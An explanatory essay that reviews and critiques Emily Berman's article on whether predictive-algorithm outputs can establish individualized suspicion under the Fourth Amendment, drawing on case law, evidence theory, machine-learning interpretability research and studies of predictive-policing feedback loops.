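# Emily Berman's "Individualized Suspicion in the Age of Big Data": predictive algorithms and the Fourth Amendment

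## What legal rule is at issue, and what does Berman claim?

Emily Berman's *Individualized Suspicion in the Age of Big Data* (2020) is an article in American constitutional law about whether a computer model's prediction can give police the grounds they need to stop, search or arrest someone. It opens with a hypothetical in which an officer pulls over a car that rolled through a stoplight and runs the license plate through her squad car's computer. The computer shows that a predictive model rates the car as likely to be carrying illegal drugs, and that the model is accurate 80 percent of the time. Based on this prediction, she searches the trunk and finds the drugs. Berman asks whether the search was lawful.

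The article appeared in the *Iowa Law Review* in February 2020 (volume 105, issue 2, cited as 105 Iowa L. Rev. 463). Berman was then an associate professor at the University of Houston Law Center. She had already written about what the government can learn by combining the records in its databases (2017) and about its use of machine learning (2018). American officials were already using algorithms to decide where to send police and whom to release on bail, and to predict who was likely to be involved in gun violence. Berman thought the police might not yet be choosing people to search based on a prediction alone, but called the idea that they soon would "far from outlandish".

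Courts decide whether the search was lawful based on what the officer knew before she opened the trunk, not on whether she found drugs. They ask whether "80 percent" was a good enough reason to search at the time.

### Probable cause and reasonable suspicion

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. In ordinary police work it requires individualized suspicion, meaning grounds for suspecting a particular person or place rather than a group to which it belongs. (There are exceptions, such as searches by consent and mandatory drug tests for railroad workers.) The police need more suspicion for more intrusive actions. An arrest or a full search requires probable cause, a substantial basis for concluding that a search would find evidence of wrongdoing. A brief stop requires only reasonable suspicion, which means specific facts that an officer can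 state, with rational inferences from them. The Supreme Court set that lower standard in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968). Searching the trunk in Berman's hypothetical requires probable cause.

The leading case on probable cause is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Illinois v. Gates* (1983). In 1978 the police in Bloomingdale, Illinois, received an anonymous letter accusing a local couple, Sue and Lance Gates, of living off drug sales. It said that Sue was about to drive to Florida, and that Lance would fly down a few days later and drive the car home with drugs in the trunk. The Court was inclined to agree that the letter alone was not enough, because nothing in it showed that the writer was honest or how he knew these things. But a detective found that Lance flew to West Palm Beach, went to a hotel room registered to Susan Gates, and drove north with a woman the next morning. The Court held that the letter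 and the journey together justified a warrant, although each leg of the journey was innocent in itself. It described probable cause as a "fluid concept" that deals in probabilities and is not easily reduced to neat rules.

In *Gates*, the Court wrote that if an informant is known for unusually reliable predictions of certain crimes in a locality, his failure to explain fully how he knows should not be an absolute bar to relying on his tip. This makes it harder to rule out predictive models on principle, because a model with a good record whose predictions come without reasons is a little like that informant. The informant, however, has presumably seen or heard something about the particular suspect.

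Reasonable suspicion works the same way but requires less evidence. The Supreme Court restated the standard in *District of Columbia v. R.W.* (2026), where an officer answered a call about a suspicious vehicle around two in the morning. As he pulled into the parking lot, two people jumped out of a car and ran, and the driver began to back away with a rear door still open. A lower court disregarded the call and the running passengers and found the remaining evidence insufficient. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that judges must consider all the facts together and that an officer needs a "particularized and objective basis" for his suspicion but does not have to rule out an innocent explanation.

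### Suspicion of whom?

The difficulty for predictions is the requirement that suspicion be "particularized." The best-known source of that requirement is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979). A judge issued a warrant to search the Aurora Tap Tavern and its bartender after an informant reported seeing tinfoil packets of the kind used for heroin on the bartender and behind the bar. Officers patted down every customer, nine to thirteen people in all. One officer felt a cigarette pack in the pocket of a customer named Ventura Ybarra and moved on. He came back a few minutes later, took out the pack and found six packets of heroin inside.

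The Court held, by six votes to three, that the search was unconstitutional even though it had turned up heroin. The police knew nothing about Ybarra except that he was in a bar whose bartender probably had drugs to sell. The Court said that "mere propinquity" to a suspect is not probable cause, which must be "particularized with respect to that person". The officers also could not justify the first pat-down as a check for weapons under the lower standard. Ybarra's hands were empty, he had threatened nobody, and the most an officer could point to was his lumber jacket, which was ordinary clothing for early March in Illinois.

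It is unclear how much particularity the Court actually requires. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), an officer searched a car with three men in it and found $763 in the glove compartment and five bags of cocaine behind the back armrest. None of the men would say who owned the drugs or money, so he arrested all three. The justices unanimously upheld the arrest of Pringle, the front-seat passenger. If only one man had owned the cocaine and nothing set the three apart, the chance that it was Pringle's would have been one in three. The Court did not make this calculation. It reasoned that people in a small car with drugs and cash are probably in business together, unlike strangers in a tavern, and that any or all of them could have been in possession. Berman counts *Pringle* among the opinions in which the Court's treatment of individualized suspicion "appears anemic or conclusory", but she insists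 that the Court has never stopped requiring it.

Berman imagines a block of Main Street where the police know that nine in ten men are selling illegal drugs. She writes that this 90 percent likelihood alone does not entitle the police to stop or search any one of the men, because individualized suspicion requires that the person has done something to draw suspicion. That may be something legal but odd, like wearing a heavy coat on a hot day, or several harmless acts that look odd together, like paying cash for a plane ticket to Miami and checking no luggage.

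Berman is probably right about what a judge would do in the block example, but the cases she cites support her less strongly than her confident tone suggests. In *Wong Sun v. United States* (1963), agents had a tip that "Blackie Toy" sold heroin from a laundry on Leavenworth Street, and they arrested James Wah Toy, who ran a laundry there. The Court found no probable cause. But nothing made it 90 percent likely that the agents had the right man, so the problem may have been too little probability rather than the wrong kind. *Ybarra* leaves the same question open. The police had no evidence that the tavern's customers bought drugs, and in a footnote the Court expressly declined to decide whether a warrant could authorize searching everyone in a place where those present will probably be carrying drugs. Berman also quotes the legal scholar Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, who observed that the Supreme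 Court has never had a case in which probability was explicitly the sole justification for a stop. These cases therefore don't show the Court rejecting a search based only on a nine-in-ten probability, though it has never approved one either.

### No number

The Supreme Court refuses to say how likely is likely enough. In *Pringle*, it called probable cause "incapable of precise definition or quantification into percentages", and Berman quotes similar language from *Gates*. The Court has also declined to make statistics a condition of a search. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), a case about a drug-sniffing dog, Florida's highest court had demanded records of the dog's performance in the field, including how often it had alerted falsely. The Supreme Court rejected that checklist and required only a "fair probability", according to the State of Tennessee's *LET Legal Update Florida v. Harris*.

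Berman reports general agreement that probable cause requires less than "more likely than not". She defines predictive accuracy as the likelihood that a prediction of criminal activity is correct, so about eight in ten of the cars flagged by the model in the hypothetical would contain drugs. That would be more than enough for probable cause if only the amount of probability mattered, so the objection must be to the kind of evidence the officer used.

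### Why "individualized" is hard to define

Statistical evidence, which Berman also calls probabilistic evidence, gives only the likelihood that a fact is true. Lawyers and philosophers were debating it long before police used predictive algorithms. The standard puzzle comes from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who published it in 1977. A thousand spectators attend a rodeo, but the organizers sold only 499 tickets, so the chance that any given spectator got in without paying is 50.1 percent. A civil claim normally succeeds if it is more likely true than not. By that standard, the organizers should be able to win against each of the thousand spectators, including the 499 who paid. But courts routinely refuse even to send such a case to a jury, because nothing points to one spectator more than another. Berman applies the example to policing, where she says the police could not arrest any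 of the thousand for trespassing, although each is more likely guilty than innocent.

Most people share the courts' reaction, but it is harder to say what is wrong with the evidence. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer has argued that nothing is inherently wrong with it, provided that the generalization is accurate. His example is a town that bans pit bulls because the breed is more often aggressive toward people. Owners of gentle pit bulls object that the town should judge each dog by its own record and ban only dogs that have bitten someone. But "dogs that have bitten someone" is also a generalization. It includes a dog that once bit a burglar and will never bite again, and it misses a dog that will bite for the first time tomorrow. The town can keep adding detail (male pit bulls, trained to fight, with a history of unprovoked aggression toward children) until the description fits a single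 animal, but it will still be predicting that animal's behavior from what dogs of that description tend to do. If every judgment about an individual rests on a generalization, then "individualized" evidence is statistical evidence with more variables.

Berman accepts much of this, including that generalizing may be unavoidable, but she argues that generalizations differ in kind. "Pit bulls" describes what a dog is, while "dogs that have bitten people" describes what a dog has done. Schauer treats this as a difference of degree, with one category more detailed than the other. Berman disagrees because the first rule lets the government act with no specific information about the individual, while the second requires some tie to that individual.

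Schauer and Berman are partly addressing different questions. Schauer's point is about the inference, since even a bite matters only because dogs that have bitten tend to bite again. One can accept that and still want, as Berman does, the inference to start from something the individual did. But her distinction settles less about predictive models than it seems to, because a model can use conduct as easily as identity. If the model in the squad car had flagged the car because of where it had been driven that month, its prediction would rest on something the driver had done, and Berman's hypothetical leaves out what the model relied on. The flagged car also isn't quite like the rodeo spectator, because the model is meant to sort some cars from others, while no one can tell the thousand spectators apart.

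Berman does not think that a fact about the individual is always enough. In *Richards v. Wisconsin* (1997), the government wanted the police to be free to enter without knocking in every drug case, since drugs are easy to flush away. The Supreme Court unanimously refused, because many drug cases carry no such risk. As Berman reads the decision, the fact that a case involved drugs was not enough by itself, but it would be enough if the police also had a reason specific to the situation, such as a suspect who already knew they were at the door. On her account, the Court still relied on a generalization, but a narrower one than the government wanted.

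Berman therefore concedes that the label "individualized" is "more legal conclusion than factual description". If the question is always which facts about a person count and how many are needed, then calling evidence "individualized" just means that it has passed the test. She does not think this makes the concept empty, but she cannot reject the 80 percent prediction simply by pointing out that it is not individualized, so she needs to explain what the requirement is for.

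### The thesis

Berman argues that the individualized suspicion requirement serves two purposes. The first is to limit the number of innocent people whom the police stop, search or arrest, which depends on accuracy. The second is to protect human dignity, individual autonomy and procedural justice (fair treatment in the process itself), and even a very accurate prediction can fail to protect any of these. Her central claim is therefore that individualized suspicion requires some degree of predictive accuracy, but that no level of statistical likelihood is enough to establish it.

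Berman sometimes makes the claim more strongly, writing that statistical evidence "should not form the basis" of a finding of suspicion at all. She calls the weaker version her primary contention, and it allows a prediction to count alongside other facts, such as a driver matching an informant's description. The officer at the stoplight had no other facts about drugs. On Berman's view, the officer's search was therefore unlawful, even if the model was right 95 percent of the time.

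## Why does Berman hold that no accuracy figure is enough?

Berman's opponents are scholars who want to hold the police to numerical standards, mostly because they distrust the reasons officers give now. New York police records reprinted in Harcourt and Meares's *Randomization and the Fourth Amendment* (2011) show that officers gave "furtive movements" as a reason for 81,692 stops in the first three months of 2009. Bambauer's *Hassle* (2015) cites an expert report that found the same phrase in 42 percent of more than two million documented stops between 2004 and 2009. An officer can imagine a furtive movement or make one up, and Bambauer argues that evidence of this kind falls disproportionately on poor and minority residents. A numerical standard would leave less room for such evidence.

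### The case for numbers

The simplest proposal is for courts to set a fixed threshold for probable cause, such as a one-in-three chance of finding evidence. Any information that established at least that chance would be enough.

Harcourt and Meares want courts to abandon the term "individualized suspicion". They argue that suspicion comes in degrees and usually attaches to groups, such as people who run from the police or have a bulge in their pocket. Under their proposal, the police would first identify a group in which every member is suspicious enough, and then choose whom to search at random. If ten cars each had a 35 percent chance of containing contraband, and 35 percent was enough, the police would draw lots rather than choose a driver themselves. Harcourt and Meares leave it to the Supreme Court, "in dialogue with the American people", to decide how much suspicion should be enough.

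Bambauer adapts a puzzle from the legal scholar Orin Kerr. In it, a sound study finds illegal drugs in 60 percent of Harvard's dorm rooms, and an officer asks for warrants to search all of them. A judge would refuse, even though 60 percent is more than probable cause requires. Bambauer thinks the problem is how many innocent people the police would search, rather than the kind of evidence they have. She would therefore judge a search program by two figures. The hit rate is the probability that a search finds evidence of a crime. The hassle rate is the probability that an innocent person in the relevant population gets searched. About 2,400 of Harvard's 6,000 resident students would have no drugs, and the police would search all of them, so the hassle rate would be 100 percent.

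Bambauer would let the police lower the hassle rate by searching a random selection of rooms. If they searched one room in twenty, they would still find drugs about 60 percent of the time, but an innocent student's chance of being searched would fall to 5 percent. She also sees an advantage in searching Harvard students, since the police now enforce minor drug laws mostly against the poor. Berman presents her as believing that this advantage outweighs the burden on the innocent students. That is a little unfair, because Bambauer uses the hassle rate to explain what is wrong with searching every room.

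### Would a number restrain the police?

Berman agrees that biased discretion is a serious problem but doubts that a threshold would solve it. The police can collect or buy huge amounts of data, including phone locations, license plate records and the files of commercial data brokers. With enough data, they could find grounds to suspect almost anyone of something, especially under the low standard for a brief stop. Berman suggests that almost everyone has committed some minor offense, such as rolling through a stop sign or bringing Cuban cigars home from a trip. If nearly everyone meets the threshold, the police can still choose whom to stop.

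This is a good objection to a threshold alone, but it is weaker against the other two proposals. Bambauer shares the worry and uses the hassle rate to address it. Random selection also keeps the officer from choosing the person. But someone still has to decide which group to draw from, and Harcourt and Meares admit that a great deal depends on that decision.

The objection also applies to the rule that Berman defends. Police already have individualized suspicion of a driver who rolled through a stop sign, because of what he did. Berman also quotes Justice Thurgood Marshall's dissent in *United States v. Sokolow* (1989), which listed behavior that courts had accepted as typical of drug couriers, including getting off the plane first, last and in the middle. Officers cited these as facts about particular suspects, without using a numerical threshold. Police who hold data on everyone are a problem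 for any standard of suspicion, so the objection doesn't show that a numerical threshold is worse than what courts use now.

### What the rule protects besides accuracy

Berman's main objection would apply even if an accuracy figure did restrain the police. It rests on the three other values she thinks the individualized suspicion requirement protects.

The first is privacy, and the dignity that depends on it. People need some part of life that officials can't enter without a good reason. The second is autonomy. Berman wants suspicion to start from what people have done because she thinks judging them by generalizations pushes them to conform. The third is procedural justice. Officials should follow known rules and give their reasons, and the person affected should be able to challenge those reasons. Berman draws on the psychologists Tom Tyler and Allan Lind, who argue that people care about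 what a process implies about their standing in society and want officials to consider their arguments.

Berman's case against relying on accuracy alone rests mostly on autonomy and procedural justice, which both lead her to ask what kind of reason the police can give. Privacy and dignity support her case less. To explain how individualized suspicion protects them, she says mainly that it makes the police less likely to stop or search innocent people, and a more accurate method would do the same.

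### Predicting and explaining

Berman distinguishes between predicting that something is true and explaining the facts at hand. Suppose an officer smells marijuana and sees smoke coming from under a dorm room door. She considers what might have caused this and decides the most plausible cause is that someone inside has marijuana. This is called inference to the best explanation. Now suppose she has only the study showing drugs in 60 percent of Harvard dorm rooms. She can give odds for this room, but she has observed nothing about it that drugs would explain. The study gives her just as much reason to search the room next door.

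The two kinds of evidence also differ in whether an error needs explaining. If the officer opens the smoky room and finds no marijuana, something unusual must have happened. Finding nothing after relying on the study needs no explanation, because the study implies that four rooms in ten have no drugs. The philosopher Martin Smith calls the first kind of support, where an error would need explaining, normic justification. Berman writes that statistical information cannot provide it, however accurate it is.

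Berman's clearest illustration is the Blue Bus case, which the legal scholar Laurence Tribe introduced in 1971. A bus forces a motorist off the road and drives away. The motorist saw only that it was blue, and the Blue Bus Company owns 80 percent of the blue buses in the city. Berman compares this with a case in which an eyewitness identifies the bus as the company's, in conditions where witnesses are right 80 percent of the time. Each kind of evidence will be wrong in two cases out of ten. But we will look for a reason if the witness is wrong, such as darkness or her not wearing her glasses, whereas we will put it down to bad luck if the ownership figure points to the wrong company.

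The two kinds of evidence are equally accurate, so any difference between them must come from something else, and Berman therefore thinks that raising the percentage would not help. The comparison also connects her argument to procedural justice, because the company's lawyer can ask the witness about the light and her glasses. The contrast is only partial, since the lawyer can also challenge the statistic, for example by showing that the company runs few buses on that road.

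### The cab experiment

Berman argues that people naturally reason by explanation, and she supports this with a well-known psychology experiment. In *Evidential Impact of Base Rates*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) described a hit-and-run accident involving a cab. The city had two cab companies, one with green cabs and one with blue, and 85 percent of the city's cabs were green and 15 percent were blue. A witness said the cab was blue. When the court tested him in similar conditions, he identified each color correctly 80 percent of the time. The experiment asked participants how likely it was that the cab was blue.

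In 100 such accidents, with cabs of each color involved in proportion to their numbers, 15 of the cabs would be blue, and the witness would correctly call 12 of them blue. The other 85 would be green, and he would mistakenly call 17 of those blue. He would therefore say "blue" 29 times and be right 12 times, or 41 percent of the time. So even when he says the cab was blue, it is more likely to have been green. But people typically answered 80 percent, which is the witness's reliability, and ignored how rare blue cabs are.

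Tversky and Kahneman then changed the problem so that the two companies were about the same size, but green cabs were involved in 85 percent of the city's cab accidents. The same calculation still gives 41 percent, but this time people took the statistic into account. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to the accident figures suggesting a cause, which is that the green company's drivers are more reckless or less competent. Berman takes the result to mean that people use a statistic when it is part of a story.

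However, Berman misreports the result. She writes that people in the second version put the chance that the cab was green at 60 percent, which would be almost exactly right, since the correct figure is 59 percent. But Tversky and Kahneman asked about blue, and the median answer was 60 percent. The story moved people about halfway from 80 percent to the correct 41 percent, so the typical answer still favored blue, the less likely color. The answers also varied widely. The experiment therefore supports Berman's claim that people find causal stories persuasive, but not her suggestion that the stories bring them close to the truth.

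Another result in the same paper is awkward for her argument. When Tversky and Kahneman left out the witness, almost everyone answered 15 percent, the share of blue cabs. So people are willing to rely on a bare statistic when they have nothing else, which is roughly the position of the officer in Berman's opening hypothetical.

### How people reason and how they should

Even if people do prefer explanations, it doesn't follow that the law should. Tversky and Kahneman present the 80 percent answer as a mistake. They also describe a study that asked 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard how likely a patient who tests positive is to have a disease, if the disease affects one person in a thousand and the test has a 5 percent false positive rate. The most common answer was 95 percent. The correct answer is about 2 percent, which only 11 of them gave. The study is no reason for hospitals to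 interpret tests the way most respondents did.

Berman has a better argument than the psychological one. In her view, courts partly make law when they decide whether facts amount to probable cause. Lawyers and judges argue over which facts should count and how much, and each decision clarifies the standard for the next case. Courts also have to consider all the circumstances, including unanticipated ones. A percentage gives lawyers and judges little to argue about beyond whether it is correct and high enough. This is a good reason to require an explanation, and it doesn't depend on people being bad at arithmetic. But courts still need a sound estimate of the probability, since a court that ignored base rates would approve more searches of innocent people.

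### Do officers really explain themselves?

The stop records from New York suggest that officers often give courts poor explanations. In *Floyd v. City of New York* (2013), a federal case about those stops, one officer testified that a furtive movement could include "changing direction" or "walking in a certain way". Another said that it usually meant someone hanging out in front of a building or sitting on the benches. Only 6 percent of the stops led to an arrest. An officer's stated reason also need not be his real one, because the Supreme Court held in *Whren v. United States* (1996) that an officer's motives don't matter as long as there is probable cause.

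Berman admits in a footnote that officers' reasons can become rote phrases, and that some of them apply to large parts of the population. She blames officers who are not forthcoming and judges who accept this, not the requirement to give reasons. That is a fair defense of the principle, but she judges numerical thresholds by how the police would exploit them in practice, and explanations by how they would work if officers and judges did their jobs. If we judge both by how they work in practice, it is not obvious that explanations protect people better.

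### Plausible cause

Berman's closest ally is the legal scholar Kiel Brennan-Marquez, who in *Plausible Cause* (2017) imagines a "Contraband Detector" that finds homes containing illegal weapons and is right about 80 percent of the time. It draws on more than a hundred variables but displays only an address. He argues that a judge should refuse a warrant based on its output alone, because probable cause requires a plausible account of wrongdoing and the police could not offer one.

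He distinguishes plausibility from probability using the example of Evan, a lanky eighteen-year-old who gets heart palpitations and reads about Marfan syndrome, a disorder that causes long, thin limbs. The diagnosis fits what Evan knows about himself, so it is plausible enough to justify calling a doctor. But it is improbable, because only two or three people in 10,000 have the condition.

The same approach helps Brennan-Marquez make sense of the decision in *Sokolow*. Andrew Sokolow had spent more than twenty hours flying from Honolulu to Miami and back for a stay of about 48 hours. He paid $2,100 for his tickets in twenty-dollar bills, checked no luggage and seemed nervous, and the agents thought he was using a false name. The Court accepted that each fact could be innocent but held that together they justified stopping him. In Brennan-Marquez's reading, the justices asked what would explain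 all the facts at once, rather than calculating how often such travelers carry drugs.

Brennan-Marquez also gives a fuller account than Berman of why explanations matter. If the detector relied heavily on race, religion or political associations, a judge would want to know, even if its predictions were accurate. An explanation also lets the judge compare the police theory with the best innocent account of the same facts, and officers who expect to explain themselves may be more careful. He concedes that many cases raise none of these concerns, and that automation might in theory be acceptable there, but he objects that nobody can be sure in advance which cases those are.

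Unlike Berman, he doesn't insist that probable cause must also meet some standard of accuracy, and he largely leaves that question aside. Berman's position is safer, because the Marfan example shows that a good explanation can be very unlikely to be true.

Another of Brennan-Marquez's examples shows how demanding his theory is. Suppose that 80 percent of homes using ten times the average amount of electricity have turned out to contain drug operations. The police can say exactly why they suspect such a home, and their reason is a fact about that particular home. Brennan-Marquez still thinks this isn't enough for a search, because the occupant might be running computer servers or cooking a great deal, and the police know too little to compare these possibilities. But if the figure is right, all the innocent explanations together account for only one such home in five. Drug production is then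 surely the best explanation of the electricity bill. So either the police may search, or the theory requires something more than the best explanation of a fact about the suspect.

### Is statistical evidence really worse?

Some philosophers accept that statistical and individual evidence differ but doubt that the difference should matter in law for its own sake. Berman cites the philosopher David Enoch and colleagues, who in 2012 described the difference as one of sensitivity. Evidence is sensitive if it would have been different had the truth been different. There would probably have been no smell without marijuana in the room, but the study's figure would still be 60 percent. Enoch and his colleagues nevertheless questioned why a court should insist on sensitive evidence if doing so leads to more mistakes. Explaining the error does little to help an innocent person whom the police have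 searched.

Enoch and his colleagues developed the best reply, which concerns incentives. If the police search dorm rooms because of the study, a student who throws away her drugs is as likely to be searched as before, so the threat of a search gives her no reason to throw them away. If they search because of smoke and smells, she can avoid a search by obeying the law. This gives Berman's concern for autonomy a practical basis, because people can then control whether the police have grounds to search them. The reply does not rule out every statistical prediction, because a model whose predictions depend on what people do could preserve the same incentive.

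### The DNA concession

Berman herself raises the most direct challenge to her claim that "no level of statistical likelihood" is enough. She quotes Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, who writes that lower courts have upheld arrest warrants that relied on DNA and other forensic matches "based on pure probabilities". In footnote 130, she allows that some statistical evidence, possibly including some forms of DNA evidence, may be so likely to be true that it "crosses the line into normic justification". She adds that computer models may one day be as reliable as DNA evidence, but that "we are not there yet".

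If a high enough likelihood is sufficient, then Berman disagrees with the defenders of thresholds only about where to set the number. She could avoid this by saying that DNA evidence is different because of how it comes about, not because the odds are so high. A person's DNA is usually at a crime scene because that person was there, and if he wasn't, something else must explain how it got there. This reply fits the rest of her argument much better, but she would have to give up the suggestion that models could qualify by becoming more reliable. It would also give models another way to qualify. A prediction based on traces of the crime itself, such as a car's repeated short trips to a known drug warehouse, might count as an explanation at 80 percent, while one based on the driver's age and address would not count even at 99 percent.

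## What changes when the prediction comes from machine learning, and would safeguards help?

Whether a prediction could ever count as an explanation depends partly on how the model produces it. Berman has in mind machine learning, in which a computer derives a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. To build the model in her hypothetical, programmers might start with records of cars that the police had searched. For each car, they would enter descriptive facts, called features, such as its age and where it had been that month, along with whether the search found drugs. An algorithm would then look for the combination of features that best separates the cars with drugs from the rest.

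A model can do well on these examples just by memorizing them, so programmers hold some records back as a test set. They give the model the features of those cars without the answers and count how often it is right. Figures like "80 percent" usually come from this test. The test covers many cars, so for any one car the output is still only a probability. Berman therefore treats a model as a very detailed generalization, of the same kind as the ownership figure in the Blue Bus case.

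A good test score can also be misleading. Ribeiro and colleagues (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a program to tell online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It scored 94 percent on posts it had not seen, but only 57.3 percent on web pages about the same two subjects, where guessing would have scored 50. The program had relied on clues like message headers and authors' names that did not help on the web pages. When the researchers removed many of those clues, the test score fell to 88.6 percent, but the score on web pages rose to 69 percent. Anyone who chose by test score would have picked the version that did worse on web pages. A police model could go wrong in the same way, because the cars that officers chose to search in the past are not typical of the cars on the road.

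### What does "80 percent accurate" mean?

Berman uses "80 percent accuracy" to mean that about eight in ten flagged cars contain drugs. But "accuracy" can also mean the share of all cases, guilty and innocent, that a model classifies correctly, and the two figures can differ greatly.

The numbers in this example are invented, not Berman's. Suppose that 200 out of 10,000 cars carry drugs, and that a model correctly classifies 80 percent of the cars with drugs and 80 percent of those without. It flags 160 of the 200 cars with drugs and wrongly flags 1,960 of the other 9,800. Only 160 of the 2,120 flagged cars, or 7.5 percent, contain drugs. That is almost four times the base rate of 2 percent, but far below the one-in-three chance that some scholars propose as a threshold for probable cause.

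To be 80 percent accurate in Berman's sense, a model that caught the same 160 guilty cars could flag no more than 40 innocent ones, so it would have to classify 99.6 percent of the innocent cars correctly. A model that never flagged any car would be useless, yet it would classify 98 percent of all cars correctly.

Berman's definition is the right one for probable cause, because probable cause concerns the car the officer wants to search. But the officer in her hypothetical knows only that the model is "accurate 80 percent of the time", which could have either meaning. An officer or judge who confused the two could approve searches even though more than nine in ten would find nothing. This is a practical reason to distrust accuracy figures, and it doesn't depend on any theory of dignity or autonomy.

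Berman's bail example could cause a similar confusion. She writes that if a risk-assessment model gets one prediction in ten wrong, it "will deny bail unnecessarily to ten people out of 100". On her definition of accuracy, those 100 are people the model flags as too risky to release, not everyone it assesses. If it assessed 1,000 people and flagged 100, it would deny bail unnecessarily to ten of the 1,000.

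### Wolves, dogs and snow

A model finds correlations, and Berman worries that some of them will be meaningless. She describes an algorithm that seemed remarkably good at telling wolves from dogs until researchers found that it relied most heavily on snow in the background. But the researchers she cites, Ribeiro and colleagues, built the bad model on purpose, training it on 20 photos they had picked so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The example shows that a model can learn the wrong thing, but not that this happens by accident. Their experiment with online posts is better evidence for Berman, since nobody planted the misleading clues in those.

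The researchers tested whether people would notice the flaw. They showed ten of the model's predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. The researchers then showed them which parts of each photo had mattered most to the prediction. After that, only three trusted the model, and 25 mentioned snow.

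This result is awkward for Berman, who cites the same pages when she writes that whether a model relies on the animals or the snow "is not something the algorithm can explain to us". That is strictly true, but the researchers could find out with a separate technique called LIME. It alters parts of the input, for example by covering patches of a photo, and records how the output changes. When Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on simple models whose workings they already knew, it identified more than 90 percent of the features those models relied on.

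LIME's explanations are not always dependable, however. *LIMEtree* (2020), a later paper on such explanations, casts doubt even on the importance of snow in the husky photo. One way to cover a patch is to fill it with its average color, but a patch of snow filled this way is off-white and still looks like snow, so the result depends on the color the researcher chooses. If the police offered such an explanation in court, the defense could reasonably ask who chose the settings and whether different ones would have changed the result.

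### Opacity

Berman argues that humans can't understand the most powerful models. As a result, nobody can tell how much weight such a model gives to race or sex, and the person searched has little basis for challenging the search. If a model flags a student's dorm room for marijuana, he can't know whether the reason was the campus's reputation, his sex, or his long hair and Grateful Dead T-shirts.

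Even if a model is intelligible, a person who is searched because of its prediction may have little to contest. Equally accurate models can disagree about the same person, as Berman pointed out in *A Government of Laws and Not of Machines* (2018), an earlier article on machine learning in security and law enforcement. "Individualized Suspicion" adds an example from consumer credit, where a comparison of 500,000 files found that 29 percent of consumers' scores differed by at least 50 points between the three credit bureaus. If models disagree about a suspect in this way, the only explanation for the search might be that the police chose one model rather than another.

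Techniques like LIME can give at least a rough idea of whether race affected a prediction, which helps with the problem of hidden factors. They do less to provide the explanation Berman demands. If the student learns that long hair raised his score, he knows what to dispute, but that doesn't give the police an explanation of why there would be marijuana in his room. Better techniques of the same kind would have the same limit.

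Courts already accept evidence from tools that most people can't explain, such as DNA tests, radar guns and drug-sniffing dogs. Berman replies that these tools establish facts, such as whether a car was going faster than 65 miles per hour. A predictive model, she argues, also judges whether many factors add up to suspicion. But the model in her hypothetical predicts that a car contains drugs, which is also what a dog's alert indicates. A better distinction would be that the dog reacts to a smell the drugs give off, while the model relies on facts that tend to accompany drugs. Under that distinction, courts could still accept models that work from traces of the crime.

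Not every police model is unintelligible, either. PredPol, a company founded in 2012, sold software that divides a city into boxes 500 feet square and marks the riskiest ones for officers to patrol. Researchers affiliated with the company published the basic formula for the predicted crime rate in a box at time *t*:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the box's long-term background rate, and the sum adds a contribution from each past crime, at time tᵢ. θ sets how much one crime raises the risk of more crimes nearby, and ω sets how quickly that extra risk fades. Anyone comfortable with the mathematics can follow this, but The Markup (2021), a news outlet, reported that predictive policing software had received few independent reviews because its makers had not released their raw data. Disclosure rules could fix this secrecy, but they would not help with a model that its own makers cannot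 interpret.

The formula also omits race. But even an intelligible model that omits race can treat racial groups differently, because where people live often reveals their race, and the crime records may reflect where the police have looked in the past. PredPol's claim that leaving race out "eliminates the possibility" of the civil rights violations seen with other systems therefore doesn't follow.

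### What a database leaves out

Courts judge suspicion by all the circumstances, but a model can use only what someone has entered in a database. Berman points out that intent, unlike a criminal record, is not easy to enter. A person can also respond to a fact that nobody anticipated, but a model can't use a feature that its programmers left out.

This is a convincing reason not to let a model decide alone, but it supports less than Berman claims. She lists compassion, empathy, hope, anger and fear as things we might want a decision-maker to use. Compassion may be welcome in an officer, but it is hard to see how anger would help anyone judge whether a trunk contains drugs. Humans don't have a clear advantage in judging intent either, since officers also have to infer it from what they can observe.

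Berman also objects that predictions treat the future as fixed, although people can always choose to defy them. This objection is stronger against denying someone bail because of what he might do than against the prediction about the car. That prediction concerns what is in the trunk now, so the driver can't defy it by choosing differently later.

### Predictions that confirm themselves

Berman's best-supported concern is that a prediction can create its own evidence. If a model predicts drug crime in one neighborhood, the police will go there and find some, and the new records will make the model look right. Similar crimes on the local college campus may go unrecorded because nobody is looking for them.

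Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out how far this can go. In their model, one officer covers neighborhoods A and B, and an urn holds a ball for every crime on record, with a different color for each neighborhood. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the neighborhood it stands for. If she discovers a crime there, she adds another ball of that color. Suppose the urn holds n_A and n_B balls, and her visits uncover crime at the rates λ_A and λ_B. The expected share of new balls that belong to A is then

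n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

when the correct share would be λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B). The old records distort the new ones, because they determine where the officer looks.

Ensign and colleagues simulated predictive policing with figures from Oakland, California. The two neighborhoods with the most recorded drug crime had 609 and 379 past incidents, and estimates of actual drug use implied 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day. On those estimates, the first neighborhood should get 56.7 percent of the patrols. It starts with 61.6 percent because the model assigns patrols in proportion to recorded incidents. It then accounts for about 68 percent of newly recorded incidents, so its share of patrols keeps growing. In the simulations, it eventually got all of them. The researchers also proved that even if the crime rates are as close as 10 and 11 percent, all the patrols end up in the neighborhood with the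 higher rate.

Crimes that residents report don't depend on where the officer is, so they weaken the feedback loop. When these reports accounted for half of the data, the error shrank but did not disappear. Ensign and colleagues then tried a correction. If the police spend 90 percent of their time in one neighborhood, the program ignores 90 percent of the crimes they discover there. Patrols then settled at about the correct shares. The correction assumes that police discoveries and residents' reports both reflect the true crime rate. The researchers admit that it might fail where reporting is uneven, as it often is.

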